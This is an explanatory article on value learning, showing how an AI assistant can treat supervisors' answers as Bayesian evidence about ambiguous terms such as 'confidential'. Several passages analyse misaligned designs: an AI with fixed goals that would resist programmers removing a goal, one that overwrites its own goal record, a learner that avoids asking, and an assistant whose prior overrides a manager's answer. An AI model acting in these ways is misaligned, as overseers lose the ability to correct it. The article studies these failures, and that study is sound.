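# Asking supervisors questions as a way for AI systems to learn values

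## What is value learning, and what makes a term ambiguous?

Value learning means building an AI system that infers from evidence what it should pursue, instead of giving it a finished statement of the goal. The evidence comes from a supervisor, the person whose values or instructions the system should follow. The supervisor may be a programmer, an operator or an ordinary user, depending on the setting. The approach goes back to 2011, when, according to LessWrong's *Value Learning*, an encyclopedia entry on a web forum, Daniel Dewey proposed giving an agent a set of possible goals, each with a probability, and revising those probabilities as the agent gains experience. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, similarly describes one version as a probability distribution over different values that changes when new information comes in. A system can wait for that information or ask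 for it.

### Why not write the values down?

A reward function is a common way to tell a machine what to aim at. It is a rule that scores outcomes or behaviour and serves as a formal stand-in for what the supervisor values. For a household robot, the rule might score paths across a room by adding points for reaching the far door and subtracting them for dirtying the rug. The robot looks for the path with the highest score. If the programmer forgot to include the rug, dirtying it wouldn't lower the score, so the robot might drive across it.

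Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, begin with how hard it is to write a reward function that always leads to the behaviour its writer wanted. They adopt the view that even a hand-written reward function is just another piece of information about what a person wants. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, compares the task to writing criteria for recognising a cat in a video, which is nearly hopeless by hand, although a program can learn to recognise cats from examples.

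Language models have changed this problem without removing it. Developers can now state values in English, and both Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents that do so. *Claude's Constitution* sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. In it, Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that clear rules are transparent and predictable, make violations easier to identify, and make it harder to talk a model into bad behaviour. But rules "often fail to anticipate every situation", and Askell and Carlsmith mostly prefer to cultivate judgment, with a short list of absolute prohibitions as a backstop. They also expect their text to be unclear, underspecified or even contradictory in places, and they want Claude to ask for clarification when an instruction is genuinely ambiguous.

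Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 700,000 conversations that found more than 3,000 distinct values in Claude's responses, and the company accepts that no document can anticipate every value that might come up. OpenAI reasons similarly in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. Both documents describe what the companies want from their products, so they are good evidence that developers no longer expect to write a complete list of values, but weaker evidence of how the models behave.

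He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on that point in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They adapted 56 rules from Claude's constitution and had five open-source language models judge whether the response in each of 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models did not all agree in more than half of the conversations. For a few, including one about equal treatment and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, they did not all agree in more than 85% of the conversations.

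This measure is strict, since one dissenter out of five counts as disagreement. Some dissenting models may also have read the rule correctly but misjudged the conversation. But He and colleagues then told all the models to interpret the five most contested rules by the same method, such as reading them narrowly. The models generally disagreed less, although the rules and conversations hadn't changed, so at least part of the disagreement was about what the words cover. For example, a rule to "minimize harm" might cover only physical injury, or also emotional and reputational damage. He and colleagues warn that a model may switch between these readings unpredictably.

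Their own remedy is to revise a rule to reduce disagreement among its interpreters, which made the judgments more consistent. This is a real alternative to value learning when the drafter knows exactly what the rule should cover. But five models can agree on a reading that the supervisor never had in mind, and the only way to find out is to get evidence from the supervisor.

### Ambiguous terms and the evidence about them

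An ambiguous term is a word in the system's goal or instructions that could still have several meanings, given the evidence so far. Each of these candidate meanings is a hypothesis about what the term covers. Words with two unrelated senses, like "bank", can be ambiguous, but so can "harm" if nobody has told the system whether it includes damage to a person's reputation. Because ambiguity depends on the evidence, a word may be ambiguous for an assistant on its first day and clear a month later.

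Everyday requests often contain ambiguous terms. An earlier edition of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. It lists clarifying questions among the remedies.

The three main sources of evidence about a term are a supervisor's answers to questions, labelled examples, and demonstrations. A labelled example is a case with the supervisor's verdict attached, such as a file that a manager has marked "not confidential". A demonstration is a recording or observation of the supervisor doing the task. For instance, an office assistant might observe which files the manager sends to clients.

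In passive learning, a system learns from labels or demonstrations it did not choose, while in active learning it chooses what to ask about. For example, if a manager happens to label a phone list, the assistant learns from that label passively. If the assistant instead picks the phone list out of ten thousand files and asks the manager to label it, it is learning actively, even if the label is the same.

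Passive evidence of a person's values, such as labels and demonstrations, is incomplete. Labels cover only the cases that somebody thought to label. Systems often learn from demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward function from a person's behaviour, but many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a shopper named Ben who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have picked up the wrong can. Other values never show up in behaviour. De Font-Reaulx, for example, values not having a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had to run away from one.

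A system need not ask about every such gap. De Font-Reaulx argues that it could fill many of them by reasoning from values it already knows. If Miriam gets a flu shot, she presumably values being vaccinated because she values not having the flu. A dislike of scorpions likewise follows from valuing one's health. De Font-Reaulx cites studies from cognitive neuroscience as evidence that human values have this structure, but does not test an AI system that infers values this way. The approach is plausible for values with an obvious purpose, but it helps less with a word like "confidential" in an office, where the purpose may be unclear. A firm might want to protect its staff's privacy, its negotiating position, or only the documents a client has asked it to guard.

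*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the rewards that systems infer from human feedback generally have no explicit link to specific human values. An assistant could predict quite well which emails a manager will approve and still contain no statement of what "confidential" covers. Asking about a term is easier to analyse when its possible meanings are written out and each has a probability.

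### Prior, answer model and posterior

The prior is the probability the system gives each candidate meaning before it receives a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability it gives that meaning afterwards. To calculate the posterior from the prior, the system needs an answer model, which is an assumption about how likely each answer is under each candidate meaning. Statisticians call this the likelihood. A simple answer model might be that supervisors usually give the answer that fits what they mean, but sometimes make mistakes because they are in a hurry or have misread the question.

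The calculation then runs as follows. For each candidate meaning, the system multiplies the prior by the probability of the answer it actually heard, if that meaning were the true one. It then divides every product by the total of all the products, so that the new probabilities add up to one. Written for a meaning m and an answer a, this is Bayes' rule:

P(m | a) = P(a | m) × P(m) / P(a)

P(m) is the prior, P(a | m) comes from the answer model, and P(m | a) is the posterior. P(a), the overall probability of hearing that answer, is the sum of P(a | m′) × P(m′) over every candidate meaning m′.

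An answer that is equally likely under every candidate meaning does not change the probabilities, however confidently the supervisor gives it. A meaning that is missing from the list, or has a prior of zero, can never gain probability, so the system cannot learn the correct meaning unless it starts with some probability. The rule works with evidence from any source. Jeon and colleagues apply it to demonstrations, comparisons between two behaviours, and even a person switching a robot off.

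### The "confidential" example

A firm tells its AI office assistant not to send "confidential" files outside the firm. Nobody has defined the word. The assistant considers three candidate meanings, S for "stamped", P for "personal" and N for "not published", with these (invented) priors:

| Candidate meaning | Files it covers | Prior | Q1: is the phone list confidential? | Q2: is the draft budget confidential? |
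|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Only stamped files | 0.5 | No | No |
| P | Stamped files and any file with personal data | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| N | Every unpublished file | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |

So far the supervisor has labelled a stamped contract containing personal data "confidential" and a published press release "not confidential". All three meanings fit both labels, because the contract is stamped, contains personal data and is unpublished, while the press release meets none of these conditions. The labels are correct but don't distinguish between the meanings, so "confidential" is an ambiguous term for this assistant.

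The assistant could now ask the supervisor either of two questions, each about an unstamped file that the firm has not published. Q1 is whether a staff phone list, which contains personal data, is confidential. The answer is no under S and yes under P and N. Q2 is whether a draft budget, which contains no personal data, is confidential. The answer is no under S and P, and yes under N.

In the answer model for both questions, the supervisor gives the answer that the true meaning implies with probability 0.9 and the opposite answer with probability 0.1.

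Real assistants face similar problems. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, reports a case connected with OpenAI's new Model Spec, in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing a restaurant. The user has mentioned a pregnancy in a different conversation, and the assistant should leave it out of the message. The pregnancy has no stamp on it, so an assistant that treated S as the whole meaning of "confidential" would have no reason to leave it out.

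### Not knowing the facts and not knowing the meaning

Armstrong contrasts two things a machine might learn from its inputs: facts about the world, which are the usual subject of machine learning, and moral facts, which some researchers have suggested adding. The office assistant can lack either kind of knowledge. Suppose it finds an unstamped spreadsheet and does not know whether the file contains home addresses. This is uncertainty about a fact about the world, and the assistant can settle it by opening the file. If the addresses are there, the assistant may know everything about the spreadsheet and still be unable to classify it, because P covers the file and S does not.

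De Font-Reaulx treats values as psychological facts, and on that view what the supervisor means by "confidential" is also a fact about the supervisor. The distinction between questions of meaning and questions of fact is therefore not sharp, but designers can still use it to decide where the system should look for evidence.

A single observation can also mix the two kinds of uncertainty, as with Ben's anchovies. Suppose the manager emails the staff phone list to a client. This fits S, under which the list is not confidential, but it fits P equally well if the manager mistakenly believes the list contains only the firm's public switchboard numbers. An assistant that ignored the second possibility would conclude too quickly that personal data is allowed to leave the firm. When the assistant asks the manager, it can mention that the list has no stamp and includes home numbers, so that the answer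 depends less on what the manager remembers about the file.

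## How can a supervisor's answer count as evidence?

The assistant receives the manager's reply as a typed word, which can change the probabilities of S, P and N only through the assistant's answer model. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) worked out an early model of this kind as part of a book-length design for an advanced AI that benefits people, a goal he calls "Friendliness". The supervisors in this design are the AI's programmers.

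### The goal as a hypothesis about something outside the system

Yudkowsky compares three ways an AI could represent its goal. It could aim at whatever its memory currently holds under the label "Friendliness", but then it could succeed by overwriting that entry with something easier. Aiming instead at a fixed description, such as fulfilling requests and not overriding people's wishes, removes the incentive to overwrite the entry but gives the AI a reason to resist correction. Suppose it has three goals and the programmers want to delete one. Its future self would then pursue only the other two, so stopping the programmers would serve its present goals better.

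The third way is to aim at something outside the AI, of which the current description is only an approximation. Yudkowsky calls this "external reference semantics". The contents of the goal become hypotheses with probabilities, and the AI has no reason to protect a hypothesis from information that might show it to be wrong. Its uncertainty about the goal also carries over to its plans. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the current description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, Yudkowsky gives the plan an 81% chance of being Friendly. (This ignores plans that turn out well even though the description was wrong.)

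What the programmers type is sensory data about this outside thing. A camera image of a red ball is evidence of a red ball because the AI expects that image if the ball is there and not otherwise. Likewise, "X is Friendly" is evidence about X if programmers often type it when X is Friendly and seldom type it when X isn't. Yudkowsky adds that the AI can look for ambiguities in its concepts and ask the programmers about them, and that their answers are the same kind of evidence. For the office assistant, the outside thing is what the manager means by "confidential", and the manager's answer is evidence about it.

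### A calculation with 100,000 possible worlds

Yudkowsky illustrates the calculation by counting possible worlds. The AI starts out 90% sure that some action X is Friendly, so X is Friendly in 90,000 of 100,000 worlds. In each world the programmers may say that X is Friendly, say that it is unFriendly, or say nothing:

| | "X is Friendly" | "X is unFriendly" | Silence | All worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
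| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |
| Posterior | 99.86% Friendly | 99.90% unFriendly | 95.24% Friendly | |

When the AI hears "X is Friendly", it knows that it is in one of the 72,100 worlds in the first column. X is Friendly in 72,000 of them, or 99.86%. If it hears "X is unFriendly", it is in one of the 9,009 worlds in the second column, and that one statement raises the probability that X is unFriendly from 10% to 99.90%.

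Silence is weak evidence too. These programmers say nothing about 20% of Friendly actions but only 9% of unFriendly ones, because they are quicker to remark on a problem. Their silence raises the probability that X is Friendly from 90% to 95.24%, which Yudkowsky calls an unintended consequence of the numbers. Silence can also mislead a system whose supervisor is out of the office, unless the answer model allows for absences.

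The programmers' statements are such strong evidence mainly because the programmers rarely make false ones. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, describe the standard measure of this strength, the likelihood ratio. For a medical test, it is the rate of positive results among people with the condition divided by the rate among people without it. The programmers say "X is unFriendly" in 90% of the worlds where it is true and 0.01% of the worlds where it is false, so the ratio is 9,000. They say "X is Friendly" in 80% of the worlds where it is true and 1% of the worlds where it is false, so the ratio is 80.

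If the programmers mentioned only half as many unFriendly actions, 45% instead of 90%, the AI would still be 99.8% sure after hearing "X is unFriendly". But if they wrongly condemned 1% of Friendly actions instead of 0.01%, there would be 900 false alarms instead of 9, and the AI would be only 91% sure. If they wrongly condemned 10%, it would be 50% sure. Programmers who already mention 90% of unFriendly actions would add little by mentioning more, because that rate can't exceed 100%, but they can keep reducing the rate of false statements by factors of ten.

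Yudkowsky admits he made up the numbers, and few supervisors have an error rate as low as the one in 10,000 he assumes for the programmers. The example is therefore a better guide to the arithmetic than to how much a real answer should count.

### The answer about the phone list

In the office assistant's answer model, one answer in ten is wrong. Suppose the assistant asks Q1, about the staff phone list, and the manager says yes. That answer had a probability of 0.1 under S and 0.9 under P and N.

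| Candidate meaning | Prior | Prior × chance of "yes" | After "yes" | Prior × chance of "no" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (stamped files) | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.90 |
| P (also personal data) | 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.06 |
| N (all unpublished files) | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.5 in both cases, so dividing by the total doubles each one. After "yes", P is the most probable meaning, and the probability of S has fallen from 0.5 to 0.10. After "no", the assistant is 90% sure that only stamped files are confidential.

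Neither answer helps the assistant decide between P and N, because both meanings imply the same answer to Q1. Their probabilities therefore stay in the ratio of three to two. But the answer also affects files that nobody mentioned. The draft budget contains no personal data and is confidential only under N, yet a "yes" raises the probability that it is confidential from 0.2 to 0.36. This happens because the manager's answer makes it less likely that the stamp alone determines what is confidential, which makes both P and N more likely.

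### The exponential answer model

The 0.9 in this calculation was an assumption. Researchers who study how machines learn reward functions usually derive such numbers from a general formula, in which the chance that a person picks an option grows exponentially with its reward. For an option c, a reward function r and a set of options C:

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(c)) / (sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every option c′ in C)

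The formula is the Boltzmann model, and researchers call people who behave as it predicts "noisily rational" because they tend to choose the better option but sometimes choose a worse one. The number β (beta) sets how often they choose the worse one. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that a person with a β of zero picks at random, and that in the limit as β goes to infinity, the person always picks the best option.

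With two options, the probability of each answer depends only on β times the difference in their rewards. Suppose the manager's true answer to Q1 has a reward of 1 and the other answer has a reward of 0. If β is 1, the manager answers correctly 73% of the time, and a "yes" lowers S from 0.5 only to 0.27. A β of about 2.2 gives the 90% used above, and a β of 5 gives more than 99%, so a single "yes" nearly eliminates S. If β is zero, the answer has no effect on S.

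A value of β can be interpreted only if the scale of the rewards is known. If the correct answer to Q1 had a reward of 10 instead of 1, the same manager would have a β of 0.22 instead of 2.2. For this reason, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fixes the unit of utility before comparing choices across several games.

The formula is also used outside robotics, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward function to their choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the exponential model as standard for this step, normally with a single β for every person and every comparison. In the paper's own version, a language model estimates how likely each choice is to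 reflect a cognitive bias. Suspect choices get a lower β, so they count for less, as a careless manager's answer would.

Jeon and colleagues offer a derivation for using an exponential rather than some other curve. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by a certain amount on average. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this, the exponential one has the highest entropy, which means that it builds in the fewest further assumptions. This is a good reason to use the formula when little is known about a supervisor, but it isn't evidence that supervisors behave this way. The formula also implies that people slip less often when more reward is at stake, which could be false. A manager who has misread the question may be just as wrong about an important file as about a trivial one.

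The basic formula also assumes that the person must pick one of the options. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses the formula to update a robot's beliefs each time a person says which of two movements they prefer. It also extends the formula to allow a third answer, "About Equal". Without that option, someone with no preference has to pick at random, and the robot would treat the pick as a real, if noisy, preference.

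### One rule for answers, corrections and demonstrations

Jeon and colleagues noticed that the same formula could cover many kinds of evidence besides answers. Their framework, "reward-rational choice", treats whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed the options. It also needs a "grounding", a rule that links each option to something the robot might do, because a reward function scores the robot's behaviour and cannot directly score a sentence or a push on the robot's arm.

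| Evidence | Options the person had | Robot behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | That behaviour |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | That path |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent by that push |
| Switching off | Pressing the switch or leaving it alone | Stopping on the spot, or carrying on as planned |
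| Praise or punishment | Praising or punishing | The path the robot took, or the one the person expected |
| Instruction | Every instruction the robot can interpret | Any path consistent with the instruction |

Once the options and their groundings are specified, the robot scores the behaviours under each candidate reward function, puts the scores into the exponential formula, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose a person switches the robot off as it heads for a rug. The person's other option was to leave the switch alone, and the robot would then have crossed the rug. The robot therefore assigns more probability to reward functions that score stopping above crossing the rug.

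The manager's answer to Q1 fits the same pattern. The options are "yes" and "no". "Yes" stands for keeping the phone list inside the firm, and "no" stands for being free to send it. If the manager later stops the assistant as it attaches the phone list to an email, that is also a choice between keeping the list and sending it. Both pieces of evidence bear on S, P and N, and the assistant can combine them by multiplying their likelihoods, provided that they are independent once the true meaning is fixed. (When supervisors' answers share a mistake, this counts the same error twice, a problem for a later section.)

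Independence can also fail less obviously, because a person who could have given several kinds of feedback has also chosen which kind to give. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a grid that contained a patch of lava, and a person who could either correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one layout, every available correction would have taken the robot through the lava, so switching the robot off made sense. A robot that took account of the unused corrections became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the switch. Similarly, a manager who deletes a draft email when it would have been easy to remove one attachment probably objects to more than the attachment.

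The framework is still in use. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and presses of an off switch, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses it to describe six kinds of feedback, including numerical ratings. The framework appeals to designers mainly because they can invent a new kind of feedback without needing a new theory of learning for it.

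To treat a person's choice as evidence of their values, the designer must guess what options the person had. Jeon and colleagues regard a wrong set of options as a major concern. Suppose a robot assumes that its user could have demonstrated any path across the room, but the user was in a wheelchair and could not take half of them. The robot may infer that the user dislikes stairs, when the user could not have climbed them. A direct question has an advantage here because the system specifies the possible answers itself, such as "yes" or "no".

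### Giving a likelihood to an answer in free text

People often don't answer yes or no. The manager might reply to Q1, "Only because it has everyone's home number on it." To apply Bayes' rule, the assistant needs to know how likely that reply would be under S, P and N. In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) consider it infeasible to model directly how people generate free-form sentences from their hidden preferences. There are at least three ways around this.

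The instruction row of the table above is one of them. Jeon and colleagues link "Avoid the rug" to every path that stays off the rug, treat those paths as equally likely, and use their average reward as the reward of the sentence. This works if the robot can tell which paths fit which sentences, which is a separate research problem. The robot also needs a list of the other instructions the person might have given.

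Language models provide another way to treat answers as evidence. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) built a shopping assistant that asks customers questions in ordinary English. Its hypotheses are the products the customer might want, such as different brands of shampoo. For each product, it uses a language model to get the likelihood of the question and answer together, then applies Bayes' rule exactly, outside the language model.

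The office assistant could do the same. Suppose a language model estimates that the manager's remark about home numbers has a probability of 0.05 under S, 0.6 under P and 0.1 under N. (These figures are invented, and the probability of those exact words would be far smaller, but only the ratios affect the result.) Multiplying by the priors and dividing by the total gives 0.11 for S, 0.80 for P and 0.09 for N. A plain "yes" left P at 0.54 and N at 0.36. The longer reply separates them more because it includes a reason that fits P much better than N.

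Abi Nader and colleagues developed a third method for robots and semi-autonomous cars whose users correct them by hand while speaking. The car has weights for features such as distance from traffic cones. A language model uses the user's words to estimate how far each weight should move and gives its confidence in each estimate. The system treats the estimate as a noisy measurement of the gap between the car's present weights and the user's true ones. The higher the confidence, the less noise the system assumes and the larger the update it makes. If the user says "Stay away!" near a cone and a puddle, the language model may mark both as relevant but propose only a cautious change. "Stay away from cones" produces a strong change to the cone weight alone.

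In simulated driving and robot manipulation, this reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with systems that learned from physical corrections alone or combined the two sources by simpler rules. The result is good evidence that words help a machine interpret a push on the steering wheel, but weaker evidence that a language model can supply accurate likelihoods when the machine has only words, as the office assistant does. In all of these language-model methods, if the model misreads the supervisor's answer, the misreading enters the calculation as if the supervisor had said it.

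### How far can the system trust its supervisors?

All these calculations depend on an answer model. In Yudkowsky's design, the programmers supply it by telling the young AI that their own statements are a good guide to the truth. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods for learning rewards from demonstrations likewise require the designer to specify β. So the people who give the evidence, or their colleagues, also decide how heavily the machine should weigh it.

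Yudkowsky accepts that this is circular but doesn't think it is fatal, because a circular statement can still be true. The circularity does limit how much an AI can learn from a supervisor's reassurance. Reliable and unreliable supervisors will both say "you can rely on my answers". If they are equally likely to say it, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the AI's confidence in the supervisor.

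An AI may also find a reason for doubt that doesn't come from its programmers. In Yudkowsky's example, a mature AI reads about human nature on the internet and concludes that there is at least a 0.2% chance that its programmers are badly deluded and have greatly overstated their confidence in everything they told it. Its confidence in anything it believes on their word alone then can't exceed 99.8%. The programmers can't reassure it by protesting, because deluded programmers would protest in the same way. Only independent grounds for trusting them would help. Hiding the source of the AI's beliefs wouldn't work for long, since a capable AI would eventually realise that programmers had put them there.

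The 99.8% is best read as a rule of thumb, because the exact limit depends on how surprising the claim is. Suppose that a supervisor is perfectly reliable with probability 99.8% and otherwise deluded, and that a deluded supervisor is equally likely to say yes or no, whatever the truth. A "yes" then raises the probability of a claim from 50% to 99.9%, but if the claim started at 1%, it rises only to 91%. Delusion is a serious rival explanation for such an unexpected answer, and its probability rises from 0.2% to 9%. Repeating the question doesn't help if a deluded supervisor would keep giving the same answer. So even a small doubt about the supervisor can matter a good deal when an answer is unexpected, and those are the answers that would correct the system most.

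Yudkowsky responds to the circularity by suggesting that the AI can test how reliable its programmers are. If they claim 99% confidence in each of 100 statements, and the AI finds that only 95 are true, it can treat "99% confident" as meaning 95% in future. Programmers therefore gain nothing by exaggerating. A lie does more damage than a mistake, because someone who lied about something basic may also have lied about how to detect errors. Someone who was mistaken about one question may well be right about how to detect errors, and the AI can use their methods to check their other statements.

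Ghosal and colleagues tried a modern version of such a test. They gave simulated people a known reward function, asked them to make choices as if it were their own, and found the value of β that best explained those choices. Four reward functions with five responses each were enough for a good estimate. When the simulated people made many errors, a robot with the fitted β learned their real rewards much better than one that assumed a β of 1, and about as well as one that knew the true value. If no good estimate is available, Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing low, because overestimating β makes the robot overconfident, while underestimating it mostly makes the robot cautious.

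However, these tests work less well for values than for facts. The assistant can open a file to check the manager's statement that it contains home numbers, but it can't open anything to check the statement that the file is confidential. Hahn and colleagues point out that scoring a source on its past record works only where the outcomes recur and someone can observe them. The calibration test is similarly limited because it measures how well people pursue a goal an experimenter gave them, and they may be worse at reporting their own values. A good record on facts is some evidence that a supervisor is careful and honest, but it is weaker evidence that the supervisor has thought through what "confidential" should cover.

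If there is no record to check, Hahn and colleagues say the system can either assume a moderate, fixed level of reliability or judge the source by how plausible its statements are. The second option is the reasoning that made delusion more likely after a surprising "yes". *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes it as a two-way influence, in which the source's reliability affects how much a message counts and the message is evidence about the source.

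Hahn and colleagues simulated agents that had to work out whether a claim was true from reports that were correct 55%, 66% or 75% of the time. Agents with fixed trust in the reports ended up about as accurate as agents that judged each report by its plausibility. The agents that judged by plausibility were also more prone to split into camps that were nearly certain of opposite conclusions, even when they never communicated with one another. These agents were learning about a fact, not about anyone's values, so the result applies to value learning only by analogy. Still, a value learner that discounts whatever it finds implausible could dismiss the corrections it needs, so moderate fixed trust looks like a reasonable starting point.

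### Evidence and commands

A simpler design would treat the manager's answer as a command. The manager says that the phone list is confidential, so the assistant keeps it inside the firm. This behavior is easy to predict and check, and it requires no priors. But the command covers only the phone list, and doesn't cover a spreadsheet of staff birthdays. An assistant that treats the answer as evidence also raises its probability that such a spreadsheet is confidential from 0.5 to 0.9.

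Evidence also remains open to correction. Suppose that after saying yes to Q1, the manager says that another unstamped file with personal data is not confidential. If the two answers are independent, they cancel out exactly, and S, P and N return to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The assistant then knows that it has learned nothing on balance and may need to ask again. An assistant that took the answers as commands would have a rule for each file and no sign that anything was wrong. Similarly, the AI with three fixed goals resists losing one, while Yudkowsky's preferred AI treats the programmers' wish to remove a goal as evidence that the goal was probably a mistake. Yudkowsky warns that attaching probabilities to goals doesn't guarantee this, because a careless design can turn the goals into stand-ins for the signals that adjust them. A later section discusses this danger.

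The main objection to treating answers as evidence is that a strong enough prior belief can outweigh them. Suppose the assistant had been 99% sure that the phone list was not confidential. With the same answer model, the manager's "yes" would lower that only to about 92%, and an assistant that simply acted on the more probable view would send the list to a client just after being told it was confidential. The manager would be right to find this alarming, even if the calculation were correct.

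A designer can treat an answer as both a command and evidence, though. When a person switches a robot off in a panic, Jeon and colleagues want the robot to stop and to conclude that whatever it was about to do had a very low reward. The office assistant could likewise obey the manager's answer for the phone list and use it as evidence about every other file.

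## Why would the system want to ask?

Asking takes up the manager's time, so the office assistant needs a reason to do it. In decision theory, the reason is that the answer may improve a decision. This is a better reason than a reward for asking, which might lead the assistant to ask about everything. The value of information is how much better the assistant expects its decision to turn out if it hears the answer before acting. The assistant can estimate this before it asks and weigh it against the burden of interrupting the manager.

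### What the answer to Q2 is worth

Suppose a client asks the assistant for the draft budget. Sending it gains 1 if the budget is not confidential and loses 10 if it is, while withholding it gives 0. These values, like the priors, are invented. The budget is confidential only under N, which has a probability of 0.2. Sending it without asking therefore has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so the assistant withholds it.

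The assistant could instead ask Q2, whether the draft budget is confidential, and then decide. The manager still gives the right answer nine times in ten.

| Answer to Q2 | Chance of hearing it | Probability that the budget is confidential | Value of sending | Best choice | Value of best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.26 | 0.69 | −6.6 | Withhold | 0 |
| No | 0.74 | 0.027 | 0.70 | Send | 0.70 |

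Asking first has an expected value of 0.26 × 0 + 0.74 × 0.70 = 0.52. The assistant would get 0 without asking, so it should ask whenever the interruption reduces that value by less than 0.52.

Q2 is useful only when the manager answers "no", because after a "yes" the assistant withholds the budget, as it would have done without asking. The assistant sends the budget only if the probability that the budget is confidential is below 1 in 11, since sending it loses 10 if it is confidential and gains 1 if it isn't. If the manager never made mistakes, Q2 would be worth 0.8. If the manager were wrong more than about 29% of the time, Q2 would be worth nothing, because even a "no" would leave the probability above 1 in 11.

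An answer is worth 0.52 when it applies to a single decision. If clients had asked for five such drafts, all unstamped, unpublished and free of personal data, one answer would apply to all five and be worth 2.6.

### Why a free answer cannot lower expected value

This holds for any question, not just Q2. Let x be an option, such as sending or withholding, and let a be an answer. V(x) is the expected value of x on present beliefs, and V(x | a) is its expected value after hearing a. An agent that asks first can pick the best option for each answer separately, so the theorem is:

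sum over a of P(a) × (max over x of V(x | a)) ≥ max over x of V(x)

To see why, imagine an agent that asks but ignores the answer and always takes the option that looks best now. It does exactly as well as an agent that never asked, because the posteriors, weighted by the chance of each answer, average back to the prior. (For Q2, 0.26 × 0.69 + 0.74 × 0.027 = 0.2.) An agent that picks the best option for each answer does at least as well, and it does better if some answer would change which option is best.

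London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit the theorem to the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1967, and note that Frank Ramsey had proved a special case four decades earlier. They list its conditions. The information must be free, and the agent's actions must not change the facts it is uncertain about. The agent must update correctly and expect to act on its updated beliefs. Its priors must also meet a technical condition, which any finite list of meanings satisfies if the probabilities add up to one.

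The condition about actions is the most likely to fail in an office. A manager who had never considered whether the draft budget was confidential might decide that it is because the assistant asked. Asking would then have changed the fact the assistant was trying to learn. Even if every condition holds, the theorem is only about averages. There is a 2% chance that the budget is confidential and the manager mistakenly says it isn't, in which case asking leads the assistant to send a file it would have withheld.

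Yudkowsky gave a simpler version of the argument in 2001. Suppose Friendliness is either X or Y. If the AI asks its programmers, it has a 90% chance of choosing correctly, and if it doesn't, it has a 50% chance. These odds are the same whether the right answer is X or Y, so the AI should ask. If a correct choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, asking raises the expected value by 0.4.

This version leaves out the stakes, which matter a great deal in the budget example. The assistant is 80% sure that the budget isn't confidential but still withholds it, because a mistake would do ten times as much harm as a success would do good. Yudkowsky includes the stakes in an imaginary dialogue, where an AI told to love its "mommy and daddy" considers turning the universe into copies of its programmer. It stops to check, reasoning that a ten-second delay is far less harmful than accidentally destroying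 the Midwest.

### How a badly built learner avoids asking

Yudkowsky adds that the reason to ask must come from the unknown thing the goal refers to, not from the AI's current description of it. Armstrong's post *Cake, or death!*, written in or before 2012, shows how a learner that judges the future by its current description can prefer not to ask, even when asking carries no penalty.

Armstrong's agent thinks it equally likely that its proper goal is to give people cake or to give them death. Under the first goal each cake is worth 1, and under the second each death is worth 1. The agent can make one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmer which goal is right, without penalty, and the answer will remove its uncertainty.

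In the naive version, the agent scores every outcome with its present half-and-half mixture of goals. If it doesn't ask, it makes three deaths, which it values at 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If it asks, it will make either one cake or three deaths, with equal probability. It values the cake at only 0.5, so it values asking at (0.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 1 and prefers not to ask. According to *Cake, or death!*, the agent's mistake is using its current goals to rank what it will do later, even though it expects those goals to change.

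The office assistant would make the same mistake if it scored future actions this way. It would assign a probability of 0.74 to a "no" to Q2, after which it would send the budget. It would score sending the budget at the current estimate of −1.2, even after a "no", so it would value asking at −0.89 and not ask.

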